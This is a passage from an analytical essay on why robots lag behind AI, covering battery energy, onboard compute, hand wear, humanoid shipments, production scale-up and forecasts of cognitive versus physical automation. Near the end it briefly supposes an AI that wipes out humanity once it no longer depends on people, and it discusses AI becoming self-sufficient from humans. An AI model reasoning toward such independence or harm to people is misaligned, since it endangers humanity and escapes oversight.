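In a comment below the essay, one reader objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity falls far short of what factory work demands. Another reader argued that someone who learned a task with touch will struggle without it, but a machine could learn the task from other signals from the start. Brooks replied that he was criticising only the use of ordinary video, not other sensors. A third reader noted that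 sceptics had once said machines couldn't learn language without experience of the things words refer to.

Brooks's claim to one reader that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks" now looks too strong. His essay cites Holson's 15 household tasks as examples of what robots can't do, but within months Physical Intelligence's robots had done ten of them using a model that relied mainly on camera images. His argument is more convincing for tasks hidden from cameras, such as finding one of several objects in a bag's pocket. Ohkawa and colleagues also report that fitting tight cables and handling fragile materials remain difficult.

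### A day's energy in five hours

The humanoid Figure 03 has a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery that its maker says lasts five hours at peak performance, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026). That works out to an average of 460 watts, while a person's body averages about 100 watts and would take 23 hours to use the same energy. The gap is smaller during physical work, when people use more than their average. But a robot that takes four times as long as a person would still need far more energy to do the same job.

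The electricity is cheap, at about 5 cents an hour if a kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents. Recharging at the robot's rated 2 kilowatts takes about 70 minutes, so it could still work more than 19 hours a day. Other humanoids run for as little as 90 minutes. The main difficulty is that the robot has to carry its energy around, and a heavier battery takes more energy to carry. If power use rises in proportion to weight, then

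Running time = e × b / (p × (m + b))

Here b is the battery's weight, m is the weight of the rest of the robot, e is the energy stored per kilogram of battery and p is the power needed per kilogram of robot. Suppose the battery stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram and the rest of the robot weighs 50 kilograms. A 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery then weighs 11.5 kilograms. Doubling the battery extends the running time from 5 hours to only 8.4, and tripling it extends the time to 10.9. The robot could never run for more than about 27 hours, however large the battery. In practice the limit would be lower, because a heavier robot also needs stronger legs and motors.

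People walk efficiently partly because their tendons store energy at each step and release it at the next. Brooks notes that current humanoids instead use powerful motors to keep their balance, which takes a lot of energy.

### What a robot can compute on a battery

Cannell has argued that robotics lags partly because computing takes so much energy, and that it will keep lagging until neuromorphic chips improve. Figure's published model sizes make a rough test possible. Its Helix system uses a 7-billion-parameter network to interpret the scene seven to nine times a second, and an 80-million-parameter network to send commands to the motors 200 times a second. Both run on the robot's own GPUs. If the larger network processes 500 tokens of image and text each time, it needs

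7 × 10^9 parameters × 2 FLOP × 500 tokens × 8 times per second = 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s

The smaller network adds little. At Sharma's 1 trillion FLOP per joule, the computer would draw about 56 watts, nearly three times the brain's 20 watts. It would provide about a twentieth of the computing power that Carlsmith thinks the brain's work requires.

The onboard computer uses only about an eighth of the robot's 460 watts, which leaves 404 watts for everything else. The table shows how long the same battery would last with other computers on board.

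| Onboard computer | Power | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| As efficient as a brain | 20 W | 5.4 hours |
| Helix (estimate) | 56 W | 5 hours |
| One H100 at full power | 700 W | 2.1 hours |
| 10^15 FLOP/s at Sharma's efficiency | 1,000 W | 1.6 hours |
| 10^17 FLOP/s at Sharma's efficiency | 100,000 W | under 90 seconds |

By this estimate, a computer that used no energy would let today's robot run only about 40 minutes longer. Cannell's point is much stronger for a robot that has to carry as much computing power as a brain. If 10^13 FLOP/s were enough, the computer's energy use would hardly matter, but a robot that needed 10^17 FLOP/s couldn't run on a battery.

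The models in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* failed most of their tasks even though simulated robots have no batteries to drain. That counts against energy as the main cause. Energy could still limit robots indirectly, because a developer who wants a robot to react quickly on battery power has good reason to keep its model small. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, while NVIDIA's example language model has 10 trillion. Cannell would have a stronger case if much larger models made plugged-in robot arms far more reliable.

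A robot also can't save energy by batching, since it has only one user. By the earlier estimates, running Qwen 3 32B at eight steps a second would take about 80 watts on board, but 1.2 watts per user in a data centre where 512 users share the chip. The extra energy use is smaller for vision, because the chip can process all the parts of an image together, but a robot that reasons in words before it acts loses that advantage.

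Sending the work to a data centre avoids the energy problem but adds delay. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that people driving a mobile robot remotely became slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. A program might cope better or worse than a person, but some jobs leave very little time for delay. The table tennis robots in Beijing had only about 300 milliseconds per shot, and Helix sends a command to the motors every 5 milliseconds.

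A robot could keep its fast network on board and send slower decisions, such as what to pick up next, to a data centre. It would still need enough computing power of its own to stay upright and put down a hot pan if the connection failed.

### Wear, falls and repairs

A robot that grasps something six times a minute for 20 hours a day makes 7,200 grasps daily. ORCA, an open-source hand, ran for 10,000 cycles without failing, which is less than a day and a half of work at that pace. Another hand's maker claims more than 300,000 grasps, or about six weeks of work. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend per grasp, that would take more than seven years.

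Pei mentions a hand with 22 degrees of freedom that costs about $6,500. If such a hand had to be replaced after 300,000 grasps, it would cost about 2 cents per grasp, or $7.80 an hour, which is more than 150 times the cost of the robot's electricity. The real cost could be much lower, because the endurance figures are minimums and a worn hand may need only a new part. The ORCA hand's joints pop out before they break, and technicians can replace the sensors on another hand without taking a finger apart. But Pei finds little evidence about how well any robot hand holds up over long periods.

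Many robots have no fingers. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry, which relies on two-jawed grippers and suction cups instead. Digit 5, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, has grippers that its owner can swap to suit the job.

Motors also limit a robot because they wear out and overheat. Ali Pour and colleagues' humanoid overheated during long sessions, so even a robot with a charged battery may have to stop and cool down.

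A robot strong enough for heavy work can also hurt people. Brooks advises staying at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot, because its motors can swing its metal legs violently when it falls. Larger humanoids can be dangerous even if small ones seem safe. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with about 16 times the energy.

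A commenter who appeared to work for Agility replied that factories can keep people and robots apart, as they already do with other industrial machines. He gave two years, or late 2027, as a conservative estimate for when a humanoid could work safely beside people in a factory. Brooks replied that he did not expect it that soon. Robots can't be kept apart from people in a home, or in a care home where a robot has to help someone out of bed.

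Wheels make falls less likely and let a robot carry a bigger battery, but Newman points out that a wheeled robot can't climb stairs or step over clutter. Brooks predicts that within 15 years many of the machines sold as humanoids will nonetheless have wheels for feet, along with simple grippers for hands.

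## How much can AI do while robots lag behind?

Roughly a third of the tasks in American jobs need only a computer and an internet connection. An AI that could do all of those tasks and nothing else would transform office work, but most of the economy also needs someone to be physically present. How much weak robots would limit AI depends on how often physical steps delay the rest of the work, and on how fast factories could build robots once they were worth buying.

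### Work that needs only a computer

Epoch AI got the figure of a third by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label every task in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The model classed 34% as remote. But a job involves many tasks, and the five most important were all remote in only 13% of occupations.

In an earlier study, Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. They relied on survey answers about things like how often workers use email or work outdoors. They wanted to know who could stay at home in a pandemic, when patients accepted a video call instead of a visit to the doctor, so they probably used a lower standard for counting a job as possible from home. Their estimate was close to what happened in October 2020, when 31.6% of continuously employed workers always worked from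 home, according to *How Many Americans Work Remotely?* (Brynjolfsson, Ozimek and colleagues, 2025).

AI can't necessarily do every task that people can do from home. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI could do 90% to 99% of the work in more than a quarter of American jobs with minimal oversight. It puts the share of labour income potentially exposed to automation by generative AI at 40%, almost twice Acemoglu's earlier estimate.

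The other two-thirds of tasks don't all need skilled hands. Erdil points out that teachers and pharmacists usually work in person but need much less dexterity than plumbers or surgeons. An AI with a screen and a simple dispensing machine might do much of a pharmacist's job. Counting tasks also leaves out how long each one takes, so 34% of tasks could account for much more or less than 34% of working time.

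### People as hands

An AI without a body can ask people to do physical work for it. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, discusses an extreme version of this, in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells each of them exactly what to do. Timothy B. Lee, of Understanding AI, thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost.

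Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, suggests that a large population of AI systems might need only thousands of people if it also had millions of robots. Lee thinks it would need far more people, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody still has to be at that mine for the last 1%.

An AI can give a worker knowledge through an earpiece, but not manual skill. It could tell a novice which pipe to cut, but the novice would still cut it badly at first. Some knowledge is also missing from the text that AI learns from. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on what particular people know about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies have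 good reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

AI could also control machines that already exist. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) notes that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since done surgery and built underwater structures by remote control. He concludes that hardware isn't the bottleneck, and that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

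That conclusion is almost true by definition, since operating a robot from a distance is a remote job. But today's AI can prove theorems and still struggle to control a gripper, so it is a long way from doing every remote job. Binder's argument gives a good reason to expect capable robots soon after AI can do all remote work, but much less reason to expect them soon after it can do most office work.

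AI might also help design better robots. Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, predicts that once AI systems have taken over AI research, their successors will learn new skills, including how to control robots, from orders of magnitude less data. If robots are clumsy mainly because they have too little data, that would solve most of the problem even without better robot hands.

### When the physical part sets the pace

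Suppose a project takes ten months, seven of them spent thinking and three on experiments and construction. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, those seven months shrink to about two days, but the other three stay the same. The speed-up is

1 / (0.3 + 0.7/100) ≈ 3.3

This is Amdahl's law again, with physical work as the part that doesn't get faster. Even instant thinking would make the project at most 3.33 times faster.

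Better thinking can also reduce the amount of physical work. If the AI planned well enough to skip half the experiments and construction, the project would go 6.4 times faster. A laboratory with enough equipment could run experiments side by side. But some steps take a fixed time however good the planning is. Testing whether a robot hand survives 300,000 grasps takes three and a half days even at one grasp per second, and a field trial of a new crop takes at least a season.

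For the whole economy, the result depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the scarcer kind of work limits output, and if it is above 1, plenty of one kind can largely make up for a shortage of the other. In its most cautious scenario, Epoch AI uses an elasticity of 0.5, roughly the figure economists use for food and other goods. Its formula for output, compared with today's, then becomes

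Output = 1 / (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

Here R is the amount of remote work and N the amount of non-remote work, both set to 1 today. Suppose AI increases remote work 100-fold and half the people it displaces take non-remote jobs. If each kind of work has the same share of workers as of tasks, N rises to 1.26 and output to about 1.9. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, so even more AI would add almost nothing to output. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities.

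| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times more remote work |
|---|---|
| 0 (work needed in fixed proportions) | 1.26 times today's |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 5.6 times |
| 10 | about 31 times |

Epoch AI thinks the high elasticity is more likely. Its main evidence is the pandemic, when about a third of American workers moved to remote work but output fell by only about 9%. It also cites a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour. Most were between 1 and 3, but the true value may be nearer 4 because studies with low estimates seem more likely to be published.

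Neither the pandemic nor past experience with skilled labour is good evidence for such a large change. In the pandemic, people did much the same work from a different place, while nurses, builders and lorry drivers carried on in person. Epoch AI itself notes that output may have held up because people could do many tasks at home all along. Skilled labour includes physical work such as surgery, and no economy has had a hundredfold increase in skilled work that could show whether it replaces unskilled work. A doubling of output is therefore much better supported than a thirtyfold increase.

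Binder thinks the tasks left to people would matter less than this suggests. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. But by the same reasoning, if robots don't improve and 66% of the work still needs people, moving everyone into that work would raise output only about 1.5-fold, unless AI also made those workers more productive. Binder's argument therefore works only once machines can do most physical jobs.

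### What people buy humanoid robots for

Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Over 60% were for entertainment, data collection or research, and about 19% were for service and guidance. Only about 4,000 were for manufacturing (13%) or warehouses and logistics (5%).

Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted about 19,100 robots over the same six months but estimated that more than 70% were for industrial and commercial use, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). The firms may be classifying the same robots differently. For example, a dancing robot owned by a rental company could count as either commercial or entertainment. Counterpoint's breakdown is more useful here because it separates performance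 from factory work. It also fits IDC's figures for 2025 (IDC, 2026), in which over 85% of humanoids were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

Unitree sold its humanoids for about $82,600 each on average in 2023, Hindustan Times reports, but for only about $23,000 two years later, a drop of 72%. Part of that drop may come from selling smaller robots, since the company's main product is now the child-sized G1, which costs about $13,500. Bank of America expects the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 by 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

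Price no longer seems to be the main obstacle. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock, in place of one $30-an-hour worker per shift, would pay for itself in six weeks. A robot that took four times as long as a person to do the same work would still pay for itself in under six months. If today's robots could do ordinary jobs unsupervised, even slowly, factories would be buying far more than 4,000 of them in half a year.

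### From 50,000 robots to a billion

Most market forecasts assume that robots will improve gradually. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, instead ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027.

| Forecast | Humanoids per year in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, in TechRepublic | up to 500,000 |
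| IDC | over 510,000 |
| Bank of America, in Fortune | 1.2 million |
| Denain and Rivière, after a surge in demand | 5 to 10 million plausible |

Bank of America's forecast already looks high. It expected 90,000 shipments in 2026, but Counterpoint expects only a little over 50,000.

Much larger numbers come from imagining that car factories switch to robots, as American ones switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from the 90 million cars the world makes each year. At 1,500 kilograms each, that is 135 billion kilograms of machinery. He assumes that robots weigh 80 kilograms and that factories could convert half of their capacity by weight:

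135 billion kg × 0.5 / 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots per year

He rounds this to a billion and thinks converting car factories might take less than five years. Without car factories, output would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 robots to a billion if it doubled every year.

Weight is a poor guide to how hard a machine is to make. A reader of Todd's essay objected that cars are fairly simple and tolerate loose fits, while robots need many small, precise joints. The reader added that a factory depends on layers of suppliers, who would all have to change too. Denain and Rivière's study of parts supports this objection. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The typical humanoid in their study needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those per year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody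 else bought any. A billion robots would need 2,000 times that many reducers.

Suppliers can expand production because reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids per year. Hands as elaborate as those on Tesla's current Optimus, which have about 50 actuators (motorised joints) each, could triple the number of reducers needed per robot.

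Factories are a smaller problem. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. With an unlimited budget, a new plant takes six to nine months to build in China. In most Western countries it takes at least two years, though refitting an American car plant could take six to ten months. Buyers in the United States may still have to wait for local factories. TechRepublic reports that Chinese companies make 97% of humanoids and that recent American rules generally keep new foreign models off the market.

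Some people expect AI to speed up robot production. Todd guesses that a superintelligence could expand production 2 to 10 times faster than people have in the past. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up?* expects output to reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. In Denain and Rivière's wartime examples, American synthetic rubber production grew fastest, increasing 4.65-fold per year. At that rate, annual robot output would take about six and a half years to grow from 50,000 to a billion. Doing it in one year would require 20,000-fold growth, far faster than any of their examples.

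Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. He uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, so the estimate doesn't depend on a single product. With 2017 production methods, such an economy could double its output about once a year, because it could build its own machine workers and reinvest most of what it made. The result would hardly change even if robots and chips cost ten times as much.

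Growth would be slower in the early years. Binder finds that total economic output would take several years to double after human-level AI arrived, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. He expects robot output to reach tens of millions within a few years. That is somewhat more than Denain and Rivière think plausible for humanoids, but his figure includes excavators and factory arms.

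Even a year's production of 10 million humanoids would be a small workforce. If each worked as fast as a full-time employee and for 3.5 times as many hours, they would do the work of 35 million people. Todd says that billions of people do physical jobs, so the robots would replace less than 2% of them.

### Dates for thinking and for physical work

Few forecasters have given separate dates for cognitive and physical automation, and those who have don't use the same definitions. The survey of AI researchers in the table is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the expert panel is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

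| Forecaster | What has to happen | Physical work? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | AI research would go faster without people than with them | No | in about 5 years |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Cotra, in Cotra and Lee | AI and robots could maintain themselves and multiply without people | Yes | more likely than not within 10 years |
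| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | The same | Yes | in about 50 years |
| 2,778 researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Yes | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Yes | 2116 |

The last two rows show why such comparisons need care. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Yet the researchers put the two milestones 69 years apart, which must be mostly because of how the questions were worded. The expert panel also expects AI to master office work in 2050, well after Cotra expects it to manage factories and mines too. It is therefore safer to estimate the gap between thinking and physical work by comparing dates from the same person.

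Cotra thinks AI will become self-sufficient about five years after it has the necessary intelligence. She thinks software holds robots back more than their bodies do, so better AI should quickly make existing designs useful. Lee thinks the necessary intelligence could exist within ten years, but his date for self-sufficient AI implies a gap of about 40 years. He gives a 10% or 20% chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient.

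Lee bases his case on earlier robots. Six years ago he wrote that Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour, seemed about to appear everywhere. They worked well and the company has grown, but they still aren't everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid that can do everything a person can to 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair. Cotra answers that if production were doubling every year, one should extrapolate the trend, as people do with solar panels. Humanoid production is more than doubling each year, but the trend is weak evidence while most of the robots are performing or collecting data.

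Manufacturing limits alone make a gap of several years likely. If software that could do any manual job appeared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière's figures imply that in 2030 factories would be making enough robots for only a small part of the world's physical work. A much longer gap would require problems that cleverer AI can't quickly solve, such as robot hands that wear out.

AI would depend on people until robots caught up. Cotra cares about self-sufficiency partly because an AI that wiped out humanity before it could sustain itself would soon stop working too. By Epoch AI's cautious formula, an extra hour of non-remote work would become about 2.3 times as valuable once remote work was abundant, even if every displaced office worker moved into a non-remote job. Pay for people who work with their hands could rise by as much, until robots could do the same work.
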